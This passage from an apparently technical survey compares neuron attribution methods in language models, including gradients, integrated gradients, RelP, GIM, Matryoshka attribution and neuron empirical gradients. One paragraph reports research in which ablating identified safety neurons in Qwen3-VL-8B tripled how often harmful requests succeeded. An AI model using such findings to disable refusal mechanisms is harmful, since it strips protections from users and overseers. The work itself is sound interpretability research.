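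They compared eight forward-only scores on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each of 3,141 sentences, they zeroed the ten feed-forward neurons with the highest scores in Llama-7B and measured the average probability of the right answer:

| Score used to choose the neurons | Probability after removal |
|---|---|
| No neurons removed | 21.5% |
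| Log-probability increase | 9.2% |
| Probability increase | 10.0% |
| Log-probability from the neuron's vector alone | 10.8% |
| Activation size ÷ target's rank | 13.0% |
| 1 ÷ target's rank | 18.1% |
| Output norm | 21.3% |
| Activation size × output norm | 22.6% |
| Activation size | 22.9% |

The target's rank is its place in the list of tokens the neuron promotes. The scores that ignore the target were useless here, and removing the most active neurons even made the right answer slightly more likely. Yu and Ananiadou suggest some of these neurons support competing tokens.

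The method can miss neurons that affect the answer mainly by activating units in later layers, because their own output weights need not favour the answer. Yu and Ananiadou call these query neurons and look for them with a second score, the dot product of each neuron's output with the input weights of important later units. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons per sentence cut the right answer's probability by 95 per cent in Llama-7B, compared with about 1 per cent for 1,000 random neurons. Few of the query neurons promoted tokens obviously linked to the answer, so a vocabulary projection would have missed most of them. An activation gradient includes both a neuron's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers.

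In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) adapt the log-probability change to whole concepts. To find neurons for hate speech in GPT2-large, they average the model's last-layer vectors over 2,000 hateful comments and feed the result back in as an input. They then switch off each neuron and add up the absolute changes in log-probability over a list of hateful words. Using one averaged vector instead of thousands of prompts saves a lot of computation, but the early layers normally receive token vectors, so they may respond differently to a last-layer average than to real text.

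### Eight scores on the same prompts

Yu and Ananiadou did not test gradient-based scores, which they name as a limitation. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared gradient-based scores with activation-based ones, but left out vocabulary projections. They used each of eight scores to select the top five neurons per layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of each of a million prompts. They then used an algorithm to group neurons that were often selected together under the same score, and tested whether the groups could account for the model's predictions on 852,263 prompts.

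A prompt counted as covered if some group of neurons passed three tests within the same set of layers. First, zeroing the group had to change the next-token probabilities substantially. Second, zeroing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in those layers had to do the same. Third, zeroing nearly all of them except the group had to change the probabilities only negligibly. A substantial change meant a KL divergence of at least 0.7 and a negligible one at most 0.2, where zero means the distributions are identical. In the second and third tests, a few neurons that rank highly on a large share of prompts were not zeroed.

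As a baseline, they took the groups obtained with activation times gradient that covered at least one prompt, and shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. This preserved each group's size and layers, and the number of groups each neuron belonged to.

| Score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
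| Activation × gradient for the actual next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
| Activation size × output norm | 2.74% |
| Activation size | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

A standardised activation is how many standard deviations a neuron's activation is from its average. The main result is that the gradient alone covered more than twice as many prompts as any activation-only score. Multiplying the gradient by the activation increased coverage by more than another 50%. Weighting activations by the output norm made almost no difference, as in Yu and Ananiadou's experiment.

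The activation-only scores fell below the baseline, but they did not do worse than chance. The shuffled groups in the baseline still consist of neurons that activation times gradient had selected, so they are harder to beat than random neurons. The smaller differences near the top of the table are harder to interpret. The tests set neurons to zero, and raw activation times gradient estimates the effect of doing exactly that. They also measure changes in the model's own predictions, which favours using the top prediction as the target. Coverage also depends on how well the algorithm groups the neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether the signs of the gradient-based scores are right, because all of these scores used absolute values.

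Shilov and colleagues also checked activation times gradient against neurons that other researchers had found by a different method. Of the 28 neurons in layer 18 already identified as carrying out addition, 17 were among the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average scores on addition prompts. For questions about weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 known neurons. The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would usually include none of the known ones.

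### The case for forward-only scores

There are still reasons to prefer a forward-only score. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that help models refuse harmful requests made with text and images in ten languages. They scored each neuron on harmful requests by multiplying its average activation by its output norm, and took the top 3 per cent in each layer. They then discarded any neuron that was also in the top 3 per cent on harmless inputs.

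They give three reasons for choosing this over gradients. It requires no particular loss or target response, it avoids backward signals that may be noisy and unstable, and it allows consistent comparisons across languages, kinds of input and datasets. The first reason is somewhat persuasive for refusals, because a model can refuse in many different words and no single token is the obvious target for the gradient.

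However, comparing harmful and harmless inputs also involves choosing a target. The comparison selects neurons that are more prominent on harmful requests, and these could detect dangerous topics without contributing to the refusal. During the search, Shi and colleagues also used a prompt telling the model that the input was harmful and that it must refuse, so some of the neurons may respond to that instruction. In gated models, averaging can also cancel out a neuron's positive and negative activations, leaving it with no score even if it strongly affects the output.

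Switching off the selected neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 19.6 to 58.4 per cent when the harm was mainly in the text. Switching off random neurons raised it only to 20.7 per cent. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test were the same in both cases. A forward-only score can therefore find important neurons when the researcher compares suitable sets of inputs. Shilov and colleagues' activation-only scores didn't use such a comparison, so their poor results aren't direct evidence against this method. But Shi and colleagues tested their neurons only against random ones, so we don't know whether a gradient would have found better ones.

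They also give no measurements to support the claim about noise. Gradients can be unstable, but in Shilov and colleagues' experiment, leaving gradients out did more damage than any noise in them.

Another common argument for size scores is that they need less compute and memory than gradients because they require no backward pass. This isn't true of all forward-only scores, since the log-probability increase requires a softmax over the whole vocabulary for every neuron. Zhao and colleagues timed it at 6.09 seconds on Llama2-7B, against 0.15 seconds for the activation gradient, and left it out of their tests on Llama2-70B because it needed too much memory. Among gradient methods, the objection applies mainly to integrated gradients, which took 19.3 seconds.

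### Looking for cultural knowledge

Activation times gradient has become common for large models because it needs only one backward pass. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses it for this reason in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cultural knowledge in six models and shows that the resulting list of neurons depends on much besides the formula.

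They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries, such as which snack is common for preschool children in the UK. *F* was the probability of the right answer. For each neuron, they took the highest score at any token position and added up these scores over the questions, giving more weight to questions that the model answered confidently. They then subtracted the neuron's score on a control version that contained only the options and instructions, to exclude neurons that merely help with the multiple-choice format. They also removed neurons that scored highly on a reading test whose answers were country names, since those might respond to a country's name rather than to information about its culture.

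The questions used to find the neurons covered food, work and sport, and the test questions covered education, family and holidays. In Gemma 3 12B, the procedure selected 8,087 neurons, most of them in feed-forward layers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on the test questions from 64.2 to 37.9 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It reduced accuracy on a test of general common sense from 79.7 to 75.1 per cent. When the same number of randomly chosen neurons were switched off instead, accuracy on the test questions was 63.6 per cent.

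The neurons were less specific to culture in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the cultural questions fell from 60.2 to 32.2 per cent, but common-sense accuracy also fell, from 76.7 to 52.0 per cent. With random neurons, it fell only to 72.8 per cent. The control questions had evidently not filtered out all the neurons that the model uses for other purposes.

Two details of the score also make it a rougher estimate of the effect of removing a neuron than the basic formula. Yamamoto and colleagues define a gated neuron's value as the dot product with its gate vector, before the nonlinearity. Setting this value to zero silences the neuron, but the first-order estimate can have the wrong sign, as in the earlier example of a gate at −2. The score also takes the maximum over positions, which leaves out any harm the neuron does at other positions. A neuron that contributes +2 at one token and −5 at another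 scores +2, although removing it would probably help.

Yamamoto and colleagues chose gradients partly because of problems with activation probability, a forward-only score that measures how often a neuron's activation is positive. It treats negative activations as inactivity, even though they can carry information in gated models. It also works better for finding neurons tied to languages than neurons tied to cultures, because nearly every token of a French text is French, while a text about French food may mention something specifically French only once or twice.

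Yamamoto and colleagues also tested neurons chosen by two methods based on activation probability, one designed for languages and the other for cultures. Switching these neurons off had a negligible effect on the cultural tests. This supports their choice of method, but they could not reproduce the published results of the method for cultures. That method had found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers, whereas the neurons they found were mostly in the lower and middle layers. The earlier work had measured perplexity on cultural texts instead of accuracy on questions, and Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that its neurons may respond to wording typical of a culture. If so, each method could be right for its own target function, since predicting the next word of a text is a different task from answering a question about it.

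## When does a gradient misjudge a neuron, and what corrects it?

Activation times gradient uses the slope of *F* at a neuron's current activation to predict how *F* would change if the activation fell to zero. The prediction fails if the slope changes as the activation falls, or if other parts of the model respond to the neuron's removal.

Two neurons with activations *s₁* and *s₂* are enough to show how badly it can fail. Suppose that both activations are 1 and that

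*F* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *s₁* − *s₂*)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network in which two neurons together account for all of *F*, but gradients and single ablations both give each neuron a score of zero. The ReLU's input is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and *F* is 1. Small changes to either activation leave the ReLU off, so both gradients are zero, and so is activation times gradient. Removing one neuron raises the ReLU's input to 0, and *F* is still 1. Removing both raises the input to 1, and *F* falls to 0.

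In the example, *F* is saturated, meaning it has levelled off, and the neurons are redundant, meaning either is sufficient alone. Ablating neurons one at a time solves only the saturation problem. If *s₁* were 2 and *s₂* were 0, the gradients would still be zero, but removing the first neuron would lower *F* from 1 to 0.

Scores can also be far too high just past a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(*x* − 10). At *x* = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the slope is 1, so the score (input times gradient) is 10.01. At *x* = 9.99 the score is zero.

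### When other parts of the model react

Later layers sometimes compensate for a missing component, an effect called self-repair. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) list several sources of self-repair from earlier research, including backup attention heads and feed-forward neurons that erase other components' output. The gradient includes compensation that already operates for tiny changes, but omits compensation that starts only after a large one. Suppose a neuron has activation *s* = 1, a backup neuron has activation ReLU(0.8 − *s*), and *F* is the sum of the two. The backup's activation is zero and stays zero for small changes in *s*, so activation times gradient predicts that removing the first neuron will lower *F* by 1. Removing it actually raises the backup's activation to 0.8, so *F* falls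 by only 0.2.

Normalisation causes compensation in nearly every language model. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. If a component's output disappears, the stream usually shrinks, and the rescaling amplifies what remains.

For example, the layer in the first section's toy network wrote (6, 4), with (2, 0) from neuron A and (4, 4) from neuron B. Suppose the model divides this vector by its root mean square, 5.10, before subtracting the second logit from the first. *F* is then 2 ÷ 5.10 = 0.39.

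| Neuron | Activation × gradient | Same, with the divisor held constant | Actual fall in *F* on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | −1.02 |

B adds the same amount to both logits, but it also enlarges the vector, so the division shrinks the difference between the logits. Removing B therefore raises *F* to 1.41. The scores in the first column add up to zero, as they would for any numbers, because multiplying the whole vector by a constant leaves *F* unchanged. In a real model, the direct contributions of everything in the stream before the final normalisation cancel in the same way. Holding the divisor constant makes the scores add up to *F* again, but leaves out B's effect on the scale.

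The softmax in attention layers can make a gradient vanish. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors. A neuron in an earlier layer can affect *F* by changing the scores. In an example from Edin and colleagues, three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Lowering the first position's score moves weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1 unless both scores fall together.

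They derive a formula for this. If *eⱼ* is the score of position *j*, *pⱼ* is its weight and *gⱼ* is the derivative of *F* with respect to that weight, then

∂*F*/∂*eⱼ* = *pⱼ* × Σ *pₖ*(*gⱼ* − *gₖ*)

where the sum runs over all other positions *k*. When every position with a substantial weight supplies equally useful information, the differences are zero and the gradient disappears. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they tested, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset.

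Multiplication can have the opposite effect and make a gradient count the same contribution twice. Attention scores are products of a query and a key, both computed from the stream. Edin and colleagues take an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5, which give a query of 12, a key of 15 and a score of 180. Setting the input to zero would reduce the score by 180, but input times gradient is 360, because the product rule adds the effect through the query to the effect through the key, and each is 180. Gated feed-forward layers also multiply two signals, so the attribution scores of neurons that feed into them can be too large as well.

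### Effects that cancel across prompts

Attribution patching, a common version of activation times gradient, estimates the effect of copying a component's value from one prompt's run into another's. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the component's values on the two prompts. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as a signed average over many prompt pairs, so opposite effects can cancel.

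Suppose a neuron always promotes "are" over "is", and *F* is the logit of the grammatical verb minus that of the ungrammatical one. The neuron contributes positively to *F* after plural subjects and negatively after singular ones, so its average contribution may be zero. That score is reasonable for finding neurons that make verbs agree with their subjects, since this neuron pushes the same way regardless of the subject, but it is misleading for finding neurons that influence the choice of verb. Checking the average against ablation wouldn't expose the problem, because signed ablation effects cancel too. The neuron's influence becomes visible when the scores for singular and plural subjects are examined separately, or when their absolute values are averaged.

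### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients address saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline *a*′ to the actual activations *a*. The score of neuron *i* is

IG*ᵢ* = (*aᵢ* − *aᵢ*′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*/∂*aᵢ* (*a*′ + α(*a* − *a*′)) dα

where the integral averages the derivative as α goes from 0 to 1.

In the two-neuron case with a baseline of zero, both activations equal α along the path, and *F* = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2α). The derivative of *F* with respect to each activation is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second, so its average is 0.5. Each activation changes by 1, so each neuron's score is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

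These scores add up to 1, which is exactly how much *F* rises from the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, calls this property completeness:

Σ IG*ᵢ* = *F*(*a*) − *F*(*a*′)

Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the whole change in *F*, but how the change is divided between neurons also depends on the path. Suppose *F* is the smaller of two inputs, the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller along the entire path. Raising the inputs one at a time and averaging over both orders gives each input half the credit. The same paper calls the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

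The scores also depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 for both neurons in the two-neuron case, *F* is 1 from the start and stays there, so both scores are zero. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" A zero baseline suits questions about removing neurons, though language models may never produce such activations in normal use. Activations from a contrasting prompt suit narrower questions. If the prompt is "The parents" and the baseline comes from "The parent", a neuron that is equally active on both prompts gets a score of zero, even if the model could not predict a verb without it.

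For neurons inside a model, researchers often define a path between two inputs and track how the neuron's activation changes along it. The exact method, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. A common shortcut averages the gradients first, then multiplies once by the total change. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two usually agree closely in transformers. Both need a backward pass for every step, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the number of steps as 20 to 300.

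### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues brought integrated gradients to feed-forward neurons in their search for factual knowledge in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Writing *P* for the probability of the right answer as a function of one neuron's activation, their score is

Attr(*aᵢ*) = *aᵢ* × ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*aᵢ*) dα

A 20-step sum approximates the integral. The formula moves only neuron *i* and holds the others at their actual values, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus it equals *P*(*aᵢ*) − *P*(0), the effect of setting that neuron to zero. This solves saturation but, like ablating one neuron at a time, misses redundancy. In the two-neuron case, it gives each neuron 0, whereas moving both together gives each 0.5.

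Dai and colleagues may not have run their method exactly as the formula describes. BERT has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so moving each one separately through 20 steps on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million backward passes. They report an average of 13.3 seconds for nine prompts, which suggests that they moved many neurons at once. Scores computed that way may not match the effects of ablating neurons one at a time, and redundant neurons can receive credit.

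A neuron with a high score on one prompt might respond to the grammar or a particular word instead of the fact. To exclude such neurons, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least 20 per cent as high as the top neuron, then kept those selected on most of the prompts. They first required 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold until each relation, such as "capital of", averaged two to five neurons per fact. The resulting average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely reflects these settings and is not evidence that facts occupy about four neurons.

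"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" tested the neurons on 27,738 facts. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Doing the same to neurons chosen by activation alone changed the probability by about −1 per cent in both tests. The neurons chosen by the attribution formula were also fairly specific, since two facts with different relations shared 0.09 of them on average, compared with 1.92 of those chosen by activation. The zeroing test's success is unsurprising because the test is close to what the formula measures. The doubling test is more informative because it goes beyond the range the integral covers.

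### Changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients need many backward passes. Another approach uses one pass but replaces the derivatives of troublesome operations. RelP, short for relevance patching, takes its replacements from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that passes the output score back through the network while trying to keep its total constant. RelP computes the same product as attribution patching, except that a modified coefficient takes the place of the gradient. GIM, the method of Edin and colleagues, changes some of the same operations and treats attention differently:

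| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Holds the divisor constant | Holds the divisor constant |
| Swish or GELU | Uses output ÷ input as the slope | Uses the ordinary slope |
| Attention weights | Holds them constant | Flattens the softmax when computing its gradient |
| Products of two signals | Halves the gradient at gates | Halves the gradient at gates and within attention |

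The change to Swish corrects the wrong sign found earlier for a gate whose dot product is −2. Dividing the gate's output, −0.24, by its input, −2, gives a slope of 0.12, and multiplying that slope by the input gives the correct value of −0.24.

GIM doubles the softmax temperature, which controls how evenly the attention weights are spread. The flatter softmax gives more weight to positions with different information, so the differences in the gradient formula no longer all vanish. Edin and colleagues intend the result to approximate the effect of changing several attention scores together. They compare the problem to a firing squad of two soldiers, where stopping only one would not save the prisoner. They acknowledge that the joint effect is the wrong target if a change would affect only one score, and that halving is a crude correction for a component that influences one factor more than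 the other.

Neither method solves the two-neuron case. RelP uses output divided by input, which is zero for a ReLU that is off, so it still scores both neurons at zero. GIM keeps the ReLU's ordinary slope, which is also zero. These methods correct particular distortions in transformers and are not a general solution to redundancy.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences such as "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to A", with names in place of the letters, where the model must predict the final name. They made 100 pairs of prompts and measured the true effects by copying values between the two runs of each pair. They then correlated these effects with each method's scores. For feed-forward layer outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP had the higher correlation overall across eight models, with the largest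 gains for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream.

The correlation of 0.956 applies to the outputs of whole layers on one kind of sentence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply RelP to individual feed-forward neurons. On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting, with one backward pass instead of ten. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) also use RelP on neurons, but they treat it as a "hypothesis generator" and check its candidates by intervening on them.

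Because RelP holds the attention weights constant, it leaves out any effect a neuron has by redirecting attention. Edin and colleagues criticise an earlier method with the same rule for discarding this information, and GIM keeps it. They tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which checks whether a model keeps its behaviour when only the highest-ranked parts retain their normal values. GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the better of two versions of integrated gradients and 0.93 for the ordinary gradient. On a measure that left out the signs of the scores, GIM was about as good as integrated gradients, so its advantage may come mostly from distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

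In a separate test that scored input tokens, Edin and colleagues also removed each of GIM's three changes in turn. Removing the frozen divisor or the halving often made the scores much worse. Removing the softmax change usually made little difference, even though it addresses the paper's main theoretical finding, the vanishing attention gradient. Most of GIM's improvement may therefore come from corrections that already existed.

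### Learning an order

Arora, Acharya and colleagues instead train scores in Matryoshka attribution, published in September 2026. The scores rank a model's components so that keeping the top *k* preserves the behaviour as well as possible for every *k*. The model's weights stay fixed.

Each component *i* begins with a score *uᵢ* of zero. Every training step then does the following:

1. Choose a random budget *k* between 1 and *N* − 1, where *N* is the number of components, and a pair of prompts, called the base and the source.
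2. Give each component a weight α*ᵢ* = σ(*uᵢ* + *c*). The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the constant *c* makes the weights add up to *k*.
3. Run the model on the base prompt, replacing each component's output with α*ᵢ* times its normal output plus (1 − α*ᵢ*) times its output on the source prompt.
4. Measure how far the result is from the behaviour on the base prompt, and use the gradient of this loss to update the scores.

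A larger budget raises every weight, so the components kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one.

The procedure can detect redundancy because it weakens many components at once. Suppose the two-neuron case also has a third, useless neuron, and all three are zero on the source prompt. With a budget of *k* = 1, each neuron starts with a weight of 1/3. The useful activations then add up to 2/3, the ReLU is on, and the gradient favours both useful neurons over the third. With *k* = 2, the useful activations add up to 4/3 and the gradients are zero, so the procedure initially can't distinguish the useful neurons from the useless one.

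The first training step is closely related to older methods. Let *Gᵢ* be the derivative of the loss *L* with respect to a component's weight. By the chain rule, it is the difference between the component's normal and source outputs times the gradient, much as in attribution patching. Arora, Acharya and colleagues show that

∂*L*/∂*uᵢ* = α*ᵢ*(1 − α*ᵢ*) × (*Gᵢ* − *G*avg)

where *G*avg is a weighted average over components. It appears because the weights must add up to *k*, so one component can gain only if others lose. At the start every weight equals *k*/*N*, which a random budget spreads evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over budgets is therefore the same as averaging gradients along a path from the source to the base. After one step, the expected scores are proportional to integrated gradients minus their average across components, except that the middle of the path counts more than the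 ends. The exact weighting is 6*t*(1 − *t*), where *t* is the position on the path, and there is a small error that shrinks as *N* grows.

This proof covers one step of plain gradient descent. Most of the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update. With its usual settings, Adam's first step depends only on the signs of the gradients, so the link to integrated gradients no longer holds. The result explains where the method starts, but the final order comes from hundreds or thousands of further steps, in which the weights are no longer equal.

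Matryoshka attribution came first on the benchmark's leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 on a secret test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. GIM's 2.13 comes from the public test set, so it is not directly comparable. Scores can exceed 1 because removing components that oppose the right answer can make the model favour it more strongly than usual. The 5.6 is for ranking connections between components. When Arora, Acharya and colleagues used their method to rank individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, it again did best on the benchmark's main measure. Integrated gradients did slightly better for some kinds of component on a second measure, which rewards small sets. They also found that the results of weak gradient methods differed from theirs for feed-forward layers but not for attention heads, so poor gradients may do the most harm in feed-forward layers.

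The method requires training and produces one ranking for a whole dataset, so it doesn't replace a quick score for a single prompt. Arora, Acharya and colleagues also applied it to weights, and found that a behaviour learned during fine-tuning could depend on a very small share of them.

### A theorem about complete and linear scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes near its current state. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method that averages over different orders of adding features. The paper is about input features, but the mathematics is the same for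 neuron activations.

A function of one activation shows why. Suppose *F* is 0 at the baseline activation of 0, and 1 at the current activation of 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 whether *F* climbs steadily to 1 and keeps climbing, or climbs to 1.5 and is falling when the activation reaches 1. Raising the activation slightly would increase *F* in the first case and decrease it in the second.

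Bilodeau and colleagues' general theorem makes two assumptions. First, the question is about the model's behaviour in a range around the current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour under consideration with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ReLU networks of moderate size meet. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model has both. No rule based only on the score can therefore reliably distinguish two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. In the worst case over models, such a rule's chances of recognising each behaviour correctly add up to at most 1, no better than a coin toss.

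The plain gradient does better on this question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always determine whether *F* is sensitive to a feature, provided the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail however small the changes are. Integrated gradients therefore lose information about the slope at the current point in exchange for information about the path from the baseline. The knowledge-neuron formula, which uses them, gives the effect of zeroing a neuron but cannot guarantee that doubling its activation will raise the answer's probability, although doubling usually did so in experiments on BERT.

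The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at identifying features to which the output was insensitive. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The tests scored input features and did not include language models, so they don't establish how often scores for feed-forward neurons fail.

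Arora, Acharya and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka attribution, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding the same number to every score changes their sum but not their order, so the sum cannot represent a change in *F*. Linearity would require each component to get the score it would have alone. But a single component has nothing to be ranked against, so its score stays at zero. They consider it more important that their method directly optimises the task of interest, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for.

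The first part of the reply is correct but proves little, since random numbers are not complete or linear either. The second part is stronger, but it holds only for the task the loss measures. A ranking trained to show which components preserve a behaviour may not show whether raising a particular activation would strengthen it. To answer questions like that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times, as Zhao and colleagues do to measure the neuron empirical gradient.

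## What is a neuron's empirical gradient, and how linear is its effect?

Zhao and colleagues measured neuron empirical gradients in two BERT models, four Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B with the following procedure:

1. Take a factual prompt from MyriadLAMA, a dataset that words each fact in many different ways. The answer has to be a single token, and the model must already predict it correctly.
2. Pick one feed-forward neuron, add a shift δ to its activation, and record the probability of the right token. Repeat this for shifts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, which takes 100 runs.
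3. Fit a straight line through the origin to the changes in probability, using only shifts between −2 and 2.

The slope of the line is the neuron empirical gradient, or NEG. If Δ*P*(δ) is the change in probability after a shift of δ, least squares gives

NEG = Σ δ × Δ*P*(δ) ÷ Σ δ²

where both sums run over the shifts. A NEG of 0.01 means that each unit of activation adds about one percentage point to the answer's probability. The sign of the slope is the neuron's polarity. Raising the activation of a positive neuron makes the right token more likely, and raising that of a negative neuron makes it less likely. As with other attribution scores, both depend on the prompt and the target token.

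### How straight the lines are

To test whether the relationship is linear, Zhao and colleagues compute the absolute correlation between the shift and the probability. They count a neuron as linear on a prompt if this correlation is at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and 2. By this test, about 92 to 97 per cent of the sampled neurons were linear in six of the models, but only 65 per cent were in Qwen2.5-7B.

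Among the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt, which are the most likely to matter, the share of linear neurons was 96 per cent in BERT-base, 88 per cent in BERT-large, 94 per cent in Llama2-7B and 92 per cent in Llama2-70B. Linear neurons occurred on all kinds of prompt, and in most models they were spread evenly over the layers.

A neuron's effect can curve a lot and still have a correlation of 0.95, as the toy network shows. Its two logits differ by 2, so the first token has a probability of 0.88. Each unit of neuron A's activation adds 1 to the difference. Lowering A by 2 reduces the probability to 0.50, while raising it by 2 only increases the probability to 0.98. The curve is 14 times as steep at the bottom of this range as at the top, yet the correlation between the probability and the shift in activation is about equal to the threshold of 0.95.

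However, the threshold may not be the main reason the shares are so high. An earlier technical report by Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, required a correlation of 0.99, and between 89 and almost 100 per cent of the tested neurons in six models still passed. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the slope can triple from one end of the range to the other.

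Zhao and colleagues chose the range of 2 based on the data. For neurons with large gradients, the average correlation fell as the range widened, and it was above 0.95 in every model at 2. For randomly chosen neurons in Llama2 models, the correlation instead rose as the range widened. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to numerical noise, since these neurons have so little effect that small shifts are hard to measure. They computed the gradients in a 16-bit format, whose precision they put at about 0.00000006. That is the spacing between such numbers near zero, but between 0.5 and 1 the spacing is about 0.0005, so rounding will erase most of these neurons' effects if software stores the probability in the same format. A low correlation can therefore mean either that a neuron's effect is curved or that it is too small to measure.

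The tested range also includes values that some neurons never produce. In BERT-base, the average minimum activation over 1,000 prompts was −0.17, because BERT's nonlinearity cannot go much lower. Shifting a typical BERT neuron down by 2 takes it far outside its normal range, so part of the fitted line describes states that BERT would not reach by itself. The line may still be useful for controlling the model.

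### The effect of measuring probability

The NEG depends on how confident the model is to begin with. Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so they respond less and less as they approach either limit. If *P* is the answer's probability, its log-odds are log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)). For two tokens this is just the difference between their logits. By the chain rule,

slope of *P* = *P*(1 − *P*) × slope of the log-odds

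The factor *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.25 when *P* is 0.5, but 0.0099 when *P* is 0.99 or 0.01. The same small change in the logits therefore changes the probability about 25 times less when the model is very confident than when *P* is 0.5.

The next table applies this to a neuron that, like A, adds 1 to the log-odds per unit of activation, on prompts with different starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | After a shift of −2 | After a shift of +2 | NEG | Correlation |
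|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.208 | 0.997 |
| 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.117 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.999 | 0.014 | 0.90 |

The neuron has the same effect on the logits in every row, but its NEG falls by a factor of 14, and in the last row it fails the linearity test. Differences in NEG across prompts therefore reflect the model's confidence as well as the neuron's influence. Comparing neurons on a single prompt is safer, because *P*(1 − *P*) starts at the same value for all of them.

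Zhao and colleagues only used prompts that each model answered correctly, so high probabilities may have been common. This could explain Qwen2.5-7B's low share of linear neurons, but so could rounding noise or stronger individual neurons. The share alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Weight gradients shrink in the same way, as they did for memorised paragraphs. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), which studies how language models choose German articles, reports that the gradients for correct articles were often too close to zero to train its gradient-based method reliably. It instead used the gradients for wrong articles, whose probabilities were lower.

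Another remedy is to measure a difference between logits, which has no upper limit. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) do this for medical multiple-choice questions, using the margin between the logit of the correct option and that of the strongest wrong one. They also intervene on parameters instead of activations, replacing each of a neuron's output weights with the average size of those weights while keeping its sign. They use a gradient to select candidate neurons, then score them by the measured fall in the margin, which includes the effect of any curvature the gradient missed.

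### Polarity and the spread of influence

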